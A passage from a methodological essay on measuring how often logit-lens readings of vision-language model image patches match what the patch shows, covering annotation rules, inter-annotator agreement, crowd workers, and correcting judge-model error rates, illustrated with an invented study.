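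All three kinds of match count towards the published rates. The abstract category is especially wide because it includes anything "semantically related to the region or the whole image context". Its three most frequent words were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which would suit almost any photograph. A patch vector can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a global match, such as "cup" for a patch of wall, may be a correct reading of the vector. But it isn't evidence that the lens describes the patch, and a photograph contains so many things that a word will often name one of them by chance.

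Krojer and colleagues don't give a match rate for concrete words alone. In one breakdown of the matching words from their lens, 65% were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global, though the accompanying text gives the concrete share as 70% to 75%. The concrete-only match rate can't be calculated from these shares, because they count words and a match rate counts patches. If every matching patch had exactly one fitting word, dropping the abstract and global ones would reduce their lens's average rate from 68% to about 44% (0.65 × 68%). The fall would be smaller if abstract and global words mostly appeared beside concrete ones, and larger if patches with a concrete word tended to have several. The shares may also be different for words from the logit lens.

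Recording the category of every match takes the annotator a few seconds and lets readers apply a stricter or looser rule later. The researcher still needs to say in advance which categories count toward her main result. Otherwise she can calculate every rate and put the most favorable one in the abstract.

### Spelling variants

A program that searches for exact strings treats "BLUE" and "blue" as different words. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They gave ten vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and used the logit lens to follow the scores of "blue" and "yellow" from layer to layer. Earlier work had looked for two forms of each colour, but they looked for six: lowercase, capitalised, uppercase, two forms with a space in front, and pieces of the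 colour's hexadecimal code where the vocabulary had them. They used the highest-scoring form to represent the colour.

For BLIP-2, one of the ten models, the visible colour ranked 170th with a single spelling and had an average rank of 2.8 with all six. A top-five rule would have missed the colour with one spelling and usually found it with six, although nothing inside the model had changed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues read the vector at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image patches, but the spellings still need to be listed. Every extra spelling also gives a word another chance to score well, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the same six forms for both competing colours.

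Veikherman and colleagues avoid a top-five cut-off altogether. They take the best rank *r* that any form of the correct word achieves and calculate the share of competing words that rank below it:

$$s=\frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{rank}(u)>r\}$$

Here *T*⁻ is the set of competing words, and the bracket is 1 when word *u* ranks lower than *r* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forms of "yellow" rank 900th and 4,000th, while "red" ranks 700th, "blue" 1,500th, "black" 3,000th and "green" 5,000th. At 900th, "yellow" outranks three of its four competitors, so it scores 0.75. This score works well when the question has a closed set of answers, as colour does. It can't show what a researcher would see if she read the decoded tokens, because she has to name the correct word and its competitors first.

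### Processing the tokens

Some methods change the vector before the lens reads it, and with it the words that appear. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, from May 2026, Saini and colleagues collected vectors for the words in image captions and calculated the principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most. They argue that the top few contain general habits of language and no information about the picture, so they subtract them from the visual tokens. For a single direction *k*, with *m* as the average caption vector, the subtraction is

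$$h' = h-\big((h-m)\cdot k\big)\,k$$

If the edit takes place at the layer that the lens reads, it lowers the logit of vocabulary item *j* by ((*h* − *m*)·*k*) times (*w*ⱼ·*k*), where *w*ⱼ is the item's row in the output matrix. (This leaves out the rescaling step that many models apply first.) Suppose (*h* − *m*)·*k* is 10 for a visual token, and *w*ⱼ·*k* is 0.8 for the comma and 0.1 for "bench". The comma's logit drops by 8, from 12 to 4, and the logit of "bench" drops by 1, from 7 to 6. "Bench" now ranks first, even though its logit fell.

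The paper's examples look impressive, but it gives no match rate and doesn't explain how the patches were chosen. It shows 11 patches from four photographs, read at layers 26 to 28. Before the subtraction, their top tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "a" and "by". Afterwards, ten of the 11 returned a content word, among them "bench", "deck" and "refrigerator". However, pushing down the most common words will bring less common ones to the top whether or not they fit. The better evidence is that a simple classifier, trained to detect 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, became more accurate after the subtraction. This suggests that the method makes visual information easier to read, but it doesn't measure how often a patch returns a fitting word.

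Processing can also make the tokens worse. Krojer and colleagues tested the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first passes the vector through a small correction for each layer, trained to bring the result closer to the model's final-layer prediction. With OLMo and CLIP, the match rate fell from 34.3% to 25.2%. Only one of the four combinations they tested improved, by less than two percentage points.

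Deleting punctuation and common words from the list is a simpler kind of processing with a similar risk. If the researcher removes three commas from the top five tokens and replaces them with the next three words, she has searched eight tokens for a match. These kinds of processing are legitimate, but she should choose them on pilot images, report match rates with and without them, and apply them when she measures the chance match rate.

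### The written rule of the invented study

The researchers in the invented study use the smaller version of LLaVA 1.5. A program draws 100 photographs at random from COCO's validation images, then ten of the 576 patches in each, and saves the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. Nobody replaces a patch because it is dull. The logit lens reads layer 26, which is close to the average best layer that Neo and colleagues reported for LLaVA 1.5, and returns the top five tokens without filtering them, merging repeats or removing any direction. The annotator sees the photograph with a square marked around the patch and its immediate neighbours. A patch has a match if at least one of its five tokens counts under these rules:

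| Decoded token | Decision |
|---|---|
| Word for an object, part, material, texture or printed text | Counts if the thing is visible in the marked square |
| Colour | Counts if visible in the square, under a separate code |
| Synonym or broader term | Counts, unless it is on the list of words that fit almost any photograph, such as "thing", "background" and "upper" |
| Fragment | Counts if it has at least four letters and its most common English completion, printed beside it, fits the square |
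| Word in another language | Counts if the dictionary translation printed beside it would count |
| Word for the scene, a mood or an activity | Does not count; the annotator records it as abstract |
| Word for something elsewhere in the photograph | Does not count; the annotator records it as global |
| Number | Counts if the square shows the numeral or exactly that many things |
| Punctuation, articles, prepositions and unprintable tokens | Never count, but keep their places among the five |

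A token that is an English word is read as that word, so "pot" means a pot and not the start of "potato". When the rules don't settle a case, the annotator records no match and flags the patch. The rules settle in advance many of the 250 doubtful patches on which a generous and a strict annotator would otherwise differ. Some of these choices are debatable, and another team might reasonably count "kitchen" as a match for a patch showing a kettle. If the researchers change a rule after annotation begins, they record the date and the reason, and apply the new version to all 1,000 patches.

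## Annotating patches by hand and measuring agreement

An annotator has to look at each patch and apply the written rule, which always takes some judgement. She may decide that a grey blur in the marked square is part of a bicycle because one of the five tokens is "wheel", and she may be stricter at some times of day than at others. A good procedure hides information that would influence her judgement, and a second annotator can show how much the result depends on who is judging.

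### What the annotator sees and answers

The annotator needs the photograph as the model received it, with a square drawn around the patch and its neighbours. In LLaVA 1.5 this square is 42 pixels wide in a 336-pixel-wide image, or one sixty-fourth of its area, so the screen should also show an enlarged crop. The crop is a poor guide on its own, because 42 pixels of brown fur could belong to a dog, a coat or a rug. Krojer and colleagues tell their judge model to rely on the full image and use the crop only for details too small to read, an instruction that also suits human annotators.

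Seeing the full photograph also leads the annotator to expect certain words. As a precaution, researchers can show her the picture first, ask her to type a word or two for what the square contains, and only then reveal the tokens. They can later find cases where she typed "pavement" but accepted "wheel". This takes longer, so they might do it for only some of the patches. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related safeguard in a study of generated images. Raters scored how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning, and also wrote down what they thought the meaning was. If raters give high scores but describe different things, their scores are weak evidence that the images share a particular meaning.

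The five tokens should appear in shuffled order, so that the model's ranking doesn't influence the annotator. Each fragment or foreign word appears beside the completion or translation that the rule requires. Such aids can also cause errors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) decoded vectors stored in the weights of two text-only language models, and graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens. One model, WikiLM, has many uncommon words in its vocabulary, so the students also saw a short dictionary or Wikipedia description of each of its words. In a published example, most of the words name positions and directions. The annotation includes "rear" and "aft" but leaves out "hind", which came with a description of a spotted fish. This may be an oversight, since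 the annotation includes "anterior" even though it came with a description of a tooth. In the invented study, the annotator follows the printed completion even when she thinks it is wrong.

The wording of the question also matters. In Krojer and colleagues' interface, annotators select all "relevant" words, and many words could be relevant to an image of a kitchen. The annotator in the invented study answers the narrower question of whether, under the rules, each token describes something in the marked square.

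The annotator also needs a button for "none of these". Geva and colleagues' instructions let annotators either enter −1 for a word that fitted no pattern or leave the cell empty, so an empty cell could mean that the word fitted no pattern or that someone had overlooked it. Krojer and colleagues' interface has an explicit option, "None of the above words match". But an annotator who ticks a word must also classify it as concrete, abstract or global, so accepting a word takes more clicks than rejecting all five, which could make a tired annotator slightly too strict.

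### Practice, order, blinding and decoys

The annotators first judge a few dozen patches from the pilot images, compare their answers and discuss the differences. The researchers can still clarify the rule at this stage. Once the real annotation starts, the annotators stop discussing patches, because a second judgment is only useful if the first has not influenced it.

A program then shuffles all the patches, because an annotator who has just seen "stove" and "pan" in several lists for one kitchen will find it easier to accept "st" in the next. Judging shuffled patches is slower than judging the ten from each photograph together, but shuffling also spreads the effects of fatigue. If she judged one lens on Monday and another on Friday, a change in her standards would look like a difference between the lenses.

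The screen should not show which method or layer produced the tokens, since unblinded assessors tend to favour the result they expect. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) blinded its raters in this way when comparing a new kind of sparse autoencoder with an older one. The raters judged whether the directions each autoencoder found had a clear meaning, and saw them in random order without knowing which autoencoder, layer or part of the model they came from. Because of a debugging issue, they judged one group separately and knew which part of the model it came from, as the paper discloses in a footnote. Reporting such a lapse takes one sentence and lets readers discount the affected results.

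In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a later comparison of autoencoders, each of five raters judged a direction from every autoencoder. This helps when some raters are more lenient than others, because a lenient rater raises the scores of all the autoencoders. It only works if raters can't tell the autoencoders apart, though, because otherwise they may be lenient towards just one.

Annotators may be able to tell which lens produced a list even when its label is hidden. Krojer and colleagues' lens returns whole words from captions, so anyone who knows both methods could guess that "UnitOfWork" came from the logit lens. Researchers can test for this by asking the annotators afterwards to guess the lens for a sample of lists. If the annotators guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the researchers should report this.

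The invented study has only one lens and one layer, so the main thing to hide from the annotator is whether the tokens came from the image shown. The researchers therefore mix in decoys, which are patches shown with all five decoded tokens from a different image. The printed completions and translations move with the tokens, so a decoy looks like any other item on the screen. The annotator knows there are decoys, but not how many or which items they are. The researchers use her answers to the decoys to estimate the chance rate. Knowing that any list might be a decoy should also make her less willing to talk herself into a match.

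### Measuring agreement

In the invented study, one annotator judges all 1,000 patches, and a second independently judges 200 of them, drawn at random. Their answers to those 200 are:

| | Second annotator: match | Second annotator: no match |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: match** | 60 | 20 |
| **First annotator: no match** | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 patches, or 80%. Some of this agreement would occur even if neither had looked at the pictures. Each annotator finds a match in 80 patches, or 40%. If they gave those answers at random, they would both say yes for 16% of patches (0.4 × 0.4) and both say no for 36% (0.6 × 0.6), and so agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

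$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.58$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 200 patches, the standard error of kappa is about 0.06, which gives a plausible range of about 0.47 to 0.70. The actual range is somewhat wider because patches from the same photograph are not independent.

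The correction for chance matters most when matches are rare. Suppose the annotators had agreed on a match for only ten patches, agreed on no match for 150, and disagreed on the other 40, with each marking a match on half of those as before. They would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.22, because two people who nearly always say no will often agree by chance. *C2R* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, reports 97.3% agreement between human annotators and an AI model on predictions of when a direction would be active. Readers can't tell how much of that agreement to expect by chance without knowing how often the answer was yes.

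The researchers also need a rule for the 40 patches on which the annotators disagree. The match rate in the sample is 30% if they count these as failures and 50% if they count them as matches. In the invented study, a third annotator decides without seeing the earlier answers. Letting the first two discuss each case is also reasonable, but the more confident or senior person may get their way. Either way, the researchers have to calculate kappa from the original answers, because no disagreements remain after they are resolved. The other 800 patches have only one annotator, so nobody will notice most of her unusual judgements there.

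### What kappa hides

Kappa can stay high even when one annotator says yes much more often than the other. If the first annotator had said yes to all 40 disputed patches and the second had said no, they would report match rates of 50% and 30%. Agreement would still be 80%, and kappa would rise slightly to 0.60, because annotators with such different match rates would agree less often by chance. Readers can see this difference if the four numbers in the table are published along with kappa.

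An expectation that both annotators share is harder to detect. Before the researchers wrote their rule, the 1,000 patches split into 150 clear matches, 600 clear failures and 250 doubtful cases. If two generous annotators each independently accept four-fifths of the doubtful patches, they agree on 92% of all patches, with a kappa of 0.82. Two strict annotators who each accept one-fifth also agree on 92%, but their kappa is only 0.75. A generous annotator paired with a strict one has a kappa of 0.59. The highest kappa therefore comes from the pair who report a match rate of 35%, even though only 15% of the patches have a match that everyone would accept.

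None of these pairs is necessarily wrong, since the doubtful patches have no agreed answer. The example shows that kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. If both annotators read "st" as "stove" because they can see a kitchen, they will agree, and a third annotator with the same habit will make the result look even more reliable. Decoys can reveal this bias, because annotators who share it will also tend to find "stove" in lists from other photographs.

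Two annotators can also agree that a patch has a match but disagree about which word matches. If one accepts only "steel" and the other only "pot", the patch still counts as an agreement in kappa. Saving each annotator's answer for every token makes these cases detectable.

### The LatentLens annotation

*LatentLens* reports the largest annotation exercise on image patches described here. To test whether their judge model, GPT-5, agreed with people, Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 instances themselves: 360 from the logit lens, 360 from a lens that searches the embedding matrix, and 300 from their own lens. Each instance was a photograph with a marked region and five candidate descriptions. Each was judged by at least one author, and by 1.8 annotators on average. An instance counted as interpretable if a majority of its annotators marked at least one candidate as concretely, abstractly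 or globally related. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 84.4% of instances, with a kappa of 0.68, which Krojer and colleagues call substantial agreement.

These figures measure agreement between the judge model and the human annotators. Krojer and colleagues don't report how well the annotators agreed with one another, although many instances had more than one, so the 0.68 is hard to interpret. If two annotators typically reached a kappa of 0.65, the model would agree with them about as well as they agreed with each other. If they typically reached 0.90, the model would be missing something that people see reliably.

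The appendix also doesn't mention using decoys or hiding from the annotators which lens produced the words. The annotators had invented one of the three lenses and could probably have recognised many of its words. But it isn't obvious how any favouritism would have affected these figures. If the annotators had been generous only towards their own lens, they would have disagreed more often with a judge model that applied the same prompt to every lens. The kappa of 0.68 is therefore modest evidence against a large bias of that kind. It is much weaker evidence against general leniency, because the annotators also wrote the judge model's prompt, with its very wide abstract category.

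Taken literally, the majority rule makes an instance uninterpretable when its two annotators disagree, but Krojer and colleagues don't say how they handled these ties. An average of 1.8 annotators per instance means that at least about a fifth of the instances had only one annotator, whose answer alone decided the result.

Pooling the three lenses probably raises kappa somewhat. On average over 15 models, the judge model classed 68% of visual tokens as interpretable with Krojer and colleagues' lens, 32% with the embedding matrix and 24% with the logit lens. Two raters who answered at random, but said yes at these rates for each lens, would reach a kappa of about 0.14 on the pooled instances because both would say yes more often for one lens than for the others. If these rates roughly hold for the annotated instances, measuring chance agreement separately for each lens would lower the reported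 kappa from 0.68 to about 0.62, which is still well above chance. Krojer and colleagues don't report kappa for the logit lens alone, and it could be higher or lower.

They also don't say which way the disagreements went. The judge model and the people differed on about 159 instances. If the judge model marked a match in half of these and the people did in the other half, their overall match rates would be the same. If the judge model marked a match in all of them, its rate would be nearly 16 percentage points higher than the human rate, and the published match rates would probably be too high.

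### Other annotations of decoded words

Geva and colleagues' study is the closest precedent in text. They sampled ten vectors from each layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2. Students had to find a pattern shared by at least four of a vector's 30 tokens, describe it, and classify it as a pattern of meaning, grammar or, for WikiLM only, names. They assigned 55.1% of the tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2. In a control using random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, the shares were 22.7% and 16%.

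The students also found patterns in random vectors, though far fewer. In WikiLM's random vectors they found no patterns of meaning or grammar, so the 22.7% came from names. A large part of WikiLM's vocabulary is names, and a random list will often contain four. The students identified the names correctly, but the pattern gave no information about the vector. Colour words could cause the same problem with photographs.

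Geva and colleagues argue that their figures are too low, because the annotators must have missed patterns that require knowledge of subjects such as European villages or linguistics. This is plausible. The work was slow, taking an average of 8.5 minutes per vector, or about 40 hours for all 280 real ones. But they don't report any measure of agreement between the students or whether the students knew which vectors were random, so we can't tell whether missed patterns outweighed imagined ones.

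In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues decoded individual neurons in a language model connected to an image encoder and tested whether the resulting words suited the picture. They kept a neuron if at least seven of its ten top tokens were English dictionary words of three or more letters, which retained half of the neurons with the strongest influence on the caption. This filter checks whether the tokens are words, not whether they describe the picture. They then scored the words automatically against the image and against captions that people had written for it. The published comparison includes no human judgement of the decoded words themselves.

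Krojer and colleagues also annotated a smaller set of 50 results from their own lens. They judged whether the phrase around a word described the patch better than the word alone, as in "large stone tower with gold clocks" compared with "clocks". The phrase helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. They sampled only from results that the judge model had already accepted, so the study shows that context often improves a good reading but gives little evidence of how often it would make a bad one look convincing.

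### Authors, hired experts and crowd workers

Authors are convenient annotators because they know the rule and need no extra pay, but they also know which result they want, which may bias their judgments. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors judged 30 randomly chosen directions from each autoencoder. They set a fairly high bar and warned that they might still be overconfident in some interpretations and miss others. Because they inspected the directions together, they had no independent answers to compare, and a reader can't estimate how large either error was.

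Hired experts have less at stake and can still understand a complicated task, but they are expensive, and studies that use them often collect few ratings per item. In the comparison of gated autoencoders, five raters judged 150 directions from one language model and seven judged 192 from another, with one rater per direction. This was a sensible way to cover many layers, but agreement can't be calculated without repeated judgements. Experts in interpretability may also share the field's habits, such as completing fragments generously. For everyday photographs, ordinary eyesight and a good command of English matter more than knowing how a language model works.

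Crowd workers, recruited online and paid by the task, are much cheaper. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid them $0.06 to check 15 images for a stated concept. At that price, three workers could judge every patch in the invented study for $12, although comparing five words with a small square would take longer and should pay more. The workers made mistakes about 13% of the time, even with clear concepts such as "lizard".

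Errors at this rate add noise and can also inflate the match rate. If 15% of patches truly have a match and a worker is wrong 13% of the time in either direction, she will report matches for 24% of patches (0.15 × 0.87 + 0.85 × 0.13). The reported rate is higher than the true rate because there are many more non-matching patches for her to mislabel. A majority vote of three workers reduces it to about 18% if their errors are independent.

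Oikarinen and colleagues improve on the majority vote with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with how common matches are to begin with. If every worker has the same error rate *η*, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{P(\text{match})}{P(\text{no match})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{a-b}$$

where *π* is the share of patches expected to match, *a* the number of yes votes and *b* the number of no votes. With *π* at 15% and *η* at 13%, two yes votes and one no give a match probability of only 54%. One vote each way leaves it at 15%, exactly where it started. On these assumptions, counting a tie as a failure is a better guess than counting it as a match, but the assumptions are doubtful for patches, where people disagree mostly about the ambiguous ones.

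One version of the method uses an image model, SigLIP, to set a separate value of *π* for each image. With this version, Oikarinen and colleagues reached similar accuracy at about a fifth of the cost of the other methods. It would be a poor choice for validating a judge model, because the supposedly human answers would already depend partly on a model's output.

They also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialised knowledge, so a study of X-rays or circuit boards would need experts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which used crowd workers to rate the interpretability of directions from 0 to 100, acknowledges that the selection of annotators "certainly influenced our results". It adds that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

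In the invented study, the researchers hire three students who have not worked on the logit lens and don't know what match rate the researchers hope for. Two of them annotate and the third settles disagreements. The researchers write the rule, prepare the decoys and answer questions during practice, but they don't judge any of the 1,000 patches.

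## Scoring matches automatically with object labels and judge models

Three students can judge 1,000 patches for one lens at one layer of one model. Comparing several lenses across many models and layers takes tens of thousands of judgements, so researchers automate them. Some compare the decoded token with the object's existing human-written label. Others use a judge model, an AI model prompted to decide whether the tokens fit the patch. Comparing with labels rejects many good readings, and judge models can accept words only loosely related to the patch.

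### Comparing tokens with object labels

Each outlined object in COCO has one of 80 category labels, such as "dog", "clock" or "person", so a program can look up which object covers a patch and check whether the decoded token names that object's category. Neo and colleagues used this method on LLaVA 1.5 and found that the category word was the top token for 23.7% of a large object's patches, averaged over 170 images at the best layer for each.

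Neo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba, with 253 images. The average fell to 6.5%, and the best layer was again late in the model (layer 25.1 of 29). Unlike LLaVA, Qwen2-VL returned some correct names in its early layers. They suggest that the component connecting its image encoder to its language model may produce better initial visual tokens.

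This kind of scoring takes almost no effort, and it always gives the same answer for the same token. But a patch fails whenever its top token isn't the category word, so the 76.3% of LLaVA's object patches that failed may include many good readings. For example, COCO has no category for sweaters and labels someone wearing one "person", so "swe", "diam" and "cross" would all fail.

Veikherman and colleagues give a similar example. They picked random visual tokens inside the outline of a plate and printed the top decoded token at every layer. The early layers were uninformative, but from the middle layers onwards the tokens included "plate", "white" and "round". All three describe the plate, but a category rule would accept only "plate". That rule would also give 0% to a lens that returned "spaniel" on every patch of a spaniel, and 100% to a less specific lens that returned "dog".

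The match rate also depends on the model's vocabulary. A long category name such as "refrigerator" may not exist as a single vocabulary item, so no top token can equal it. Qwen2-VL's vocabulary contains many Chinese words, and the Chinese word for "dog" doesn't match the English label. Neo and colleagues don't report how many failures were near misses of this kind. The drop from 23.7% to 6.5% could therefore mean that Qwen2-VL's visual tokens are harder to read, or that English category names suit its vocabulary less well.

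Richer labels would help. The dataset that Veikherman and colleagues used also records attributes such as colour, so "white" could count as a match for a patch showing a white plate. A researcher could also add synonyms, breeds and parts, but each added word makes an accidental match more likely.

Labels can also make a lens look better than it is. If "dog" were the top reading on every patch of a photograph, including the grass, all the patches on the dog would count as matches, and a match rate for those patches alone wouldn't reveal the problem. One of the image classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied often named the object on background patches too, so it is well worth running the same count on patches away from the object, which takes only a few extra lines of code.

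### How a judge model scores a patch

Krojer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. Each request contained the photograph with a red box around the region, an enlarged crop and five words from one lens. GPT-5 returned its reasoning, a verdict on whether the patch was interpretable, and lists of the words it classed as concrete, abstract or global. A visual token counted as "interpretable" if GPT-5 accepted at least one word.

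They used this judge to compare the logit lens, the embedding lens (which searches the model's input matrix) and their own method, LatentLens, which searches a much larger collection of vectors. They built this collection by running nearly three million short picture descriptions through the language model and storing vectors for their words at eight layers. The judge received only the closest words, without the descriptions around them.

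For each of the nine models trained for the study, the LatentLens paper scored 100 patches at nine layers with each lens, which took 24,300 requests in total. It also tested six existing models, including LLaVA 1.5. Averaged over all 15 models and every layer read, the scores were 68% for LatentLens, 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

The logit lens's average rate ranged from 7.1% to 34.3% across the nine trained models, and the rate in early layers was always below 25%. All the models built on OLMo reached rates of 60% to 80% in late layers, but three other combinations showed no such rise. The rates for single layers are rough because each is based on only 100 patches. At a rate of 70%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about nine percentage points either way.

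### What the judge's prompt accepts

The prompt presents GPT-5 as a specialist in "connecting textual concepts to specific image regions" and has it judge how strongly each word relates to the box. It describes three kinds of relation in detail but never an unrelated word. This wording encourages GPT-5 to look for connections, although it could still answer that nothing fitted, and did so for most of the logit lens's lists. The prompt also gives no rule for word fragments or for words that suit almost any photograph.

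Its wide abstract category includes qualities such as "elegant" and cultural associations such as luxury. For a patch of tablecloth in a restaurant, "luxury", "dinner" and "elegant" could all count as matches, but none would show that the lens had read anything from the tablecloth in particular. This breadth is defensible because Krojer and colleagues wanted to know whether visual tokens resemble meaningful language. But it means that 68% is the share of visual tokens for which at least one of five words was somehow related to the patch or its photograph.

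A yes-or-no verdict also misses differences in quality. In three of their models, Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens with smaller random samples of its stored vectors. The judge classed 71.6% of visual tokens as interpretable with all the vectors, and still classed 58.4% as interpretable with a thousandth of them. They explain that a smaller collection makes the descriptions less precise without greatly changing whether a token counts as interpretable. For example, the judge would accept both "building" and "belfry" for a bell tower, though "belfry" is much more specific.

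They also tried giving the judge whole phrases instead of single words. People could cope with the extra context, but the judge's verdicts became less consistent. It missed some connections, and for other patches it gave reasoning based on associations where there may have been none. A phrase contains more that can be connected with the picture, much as seeing a kitchen helps an annotator turn "st" into "stove". Using single words was therefore sensible and probably reduced the problem. The judge may still over-interpret single words, especially since it is prompted to give reasoning and to accept such a wide range of relations.

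### Two similar figures that measure different things

Neo and colleagues' 23.7% and Krojer and colleagues' 24% both describe the logit lens on image patches, and someone could easily take one as confirmation of the other. They have little in common except the lens:

| | Neo and colleagues: 23.7% | Krojer and colleagues: 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA 1.5 | Average of 15 models |
| Patches | On a large, labelled object | Drawn at random |
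| Layer | Best layer for each image | Average of early and late layers |
| Words read | Top token only | Top five |
| What counts | The object's category name | Any word related to the patch or the picture |
| Scorer | COCO labels | GPT-5 |

Using large objects and a favourable layer raises Neo and colleagues' match rate, while allowing only one token and requiring the exact name lowers it. Five chances to match and a broad matching rule raise the other rate, but including blank walls and early layers where the logit lens rarely works lowers it. The two rates are nearly the same by coincidence.

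At around layer 25, the logit lens scored about 24% under the exact-name rule in LLaVA and 60% to 80% under the judge's rule in the OLMo models. The models differ too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the scoring rule. Measuring the rule's effect would require applying both rules to the same patches, layer and decoded tokens.

### Correcting a match rate for judge error

The share of patches that a judge accepts is not the true match rate unless the judge is perfect or its mistakes happen to cancel out. Let *θ* be the true match rate, *q*₁ the share of matches that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of non-matches that it rejects. The judged rate *p* combines correctly accepted matches with wrongly accepted non-matches:

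$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. Researchers can estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ by having people label some of the same items, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also explains.

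For the patch judge, only the overall agreement with the hand annotation is available, which was 84.4%. Purely as an illustration, suppose GPT-5 were right 84.4% of the time on matches and non-matches alike. The logit lens's 24% would then become

$$\theta=\frac{0.24+0.844-1}{0.844+0.844-1}=\frac{0.084}{0.688}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. Out of 1,000 patches, 122 would have a true match, and the judge would accept 103 of them. It would also accept 137 of the 878 patches without one. Those add up to the observed 240, and more than half of them would be mistakes. LatentLens's 68% would rise to about 76%, because with so many true matches the judge would wrongly reject 119 patches and wrongly accept only 37. The embedding lens's 32% would fall to about 24%.

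Judge error pulls low rates up and high rates down. If the judge is equally likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one, the errors cancel out when the true rate is 50%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so the errors cancel out at 75%. This judge would report a rate of 30% even if every answer were wrong.

The correction treats the human answers as correct. A corrected 12% would therefore still count abstract and global words, because the annotators counted them, and would reflect any leniency the annotators shared.

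### Why each lens needs its own error rates

The 12% in the illustration depends on assuming that the judge was equally accurate on both kinds of patch. If agreement on the logit lens was 84.4%, the true rate could range from 8.4% (24% minus 15.6%), if every mistake was a wrongly accepted patch, to 39.6% (24% plus 15.6%), if every mistake was a wrongly rejected one.

Judge models may well lean towards acceptance, at least on vague questions. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared how three judge models and a group of people assessed explanations of software failures. The judges agreed well with people on criteria about causes and useful actions, but all three passed explanations more readily than people did. The difference was largest for brevity, a more subjective criterion, on which the judges passed about 90% of explanations. Software explanations are very different from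 image patches, but the result suggests that a judge will be more reliable on whether the box contains steel than on whether "luxury" suits it.

The judge's error rates may also differ between lenses. A wrong list from the logit lens often contains fragments or programming terms such as "classpath", which a judge can easily reject. LatentLens takes whole words from picture descriptions, so even its wrong answers tend to be plausible things to find in a photograph. Suppose the judge accepted 84.4% of true matches for both lenses but wrongly accepted 10% of the logit lens's non-matches and 30% of LatentLens's. The corrected rates would be about 19% and 70%, a gap of 51 percentage points, compared with 64 points when the error rates were assumed to be the same for both lenses.

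*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared error rates can mislead. It compares two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judge models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

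The shared correction failed because the judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts matches and non-matches equally often has a *J* of 0. For Gemma 3's biology answers, *J* was 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the other numbers. A correction that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

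The comparison of lenses is more reliable. In the illustration, *J* is 0.69, and LatentLens's judged rate is 44 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. If agreement was 84.4% for each lens, LatentLens's true rate would be at least 52.4% and the logit lens's at most 39.6%, regardless of the direction of the errors. The order of the embedding lens and the logit lens is much less certain because their judged rates are only eight points apart, so either could be ahead under the same assumption.

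Fiedler recommends reporting *q*₀, *q*₁ and *J* for each system, with their uncertainty. The hand annotation could give rough estimates of these for each lens. If 12% of its 360 logit-lens instances were true matches and the judge had the error rates in the illustration, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give the corrected rate a 95% interval of about 7% to 18%. Most of that uncertainty comes from how the judge scores non-matches, so when matches are rare, extra human labels are most useful for non-matches.

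In the invented study, the researchers could use their hand-annotated patches from layer 26 to measure a judge model's errors, then let it score the other 31 layers. They would give it their written rule instead of a general question about related words. They would also need to annotate some patches from other layers, because a judge that scores layer 26 accurately may make different mistakes on the nonsense that early layers often return.

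### What recent work on automated evaluation adds

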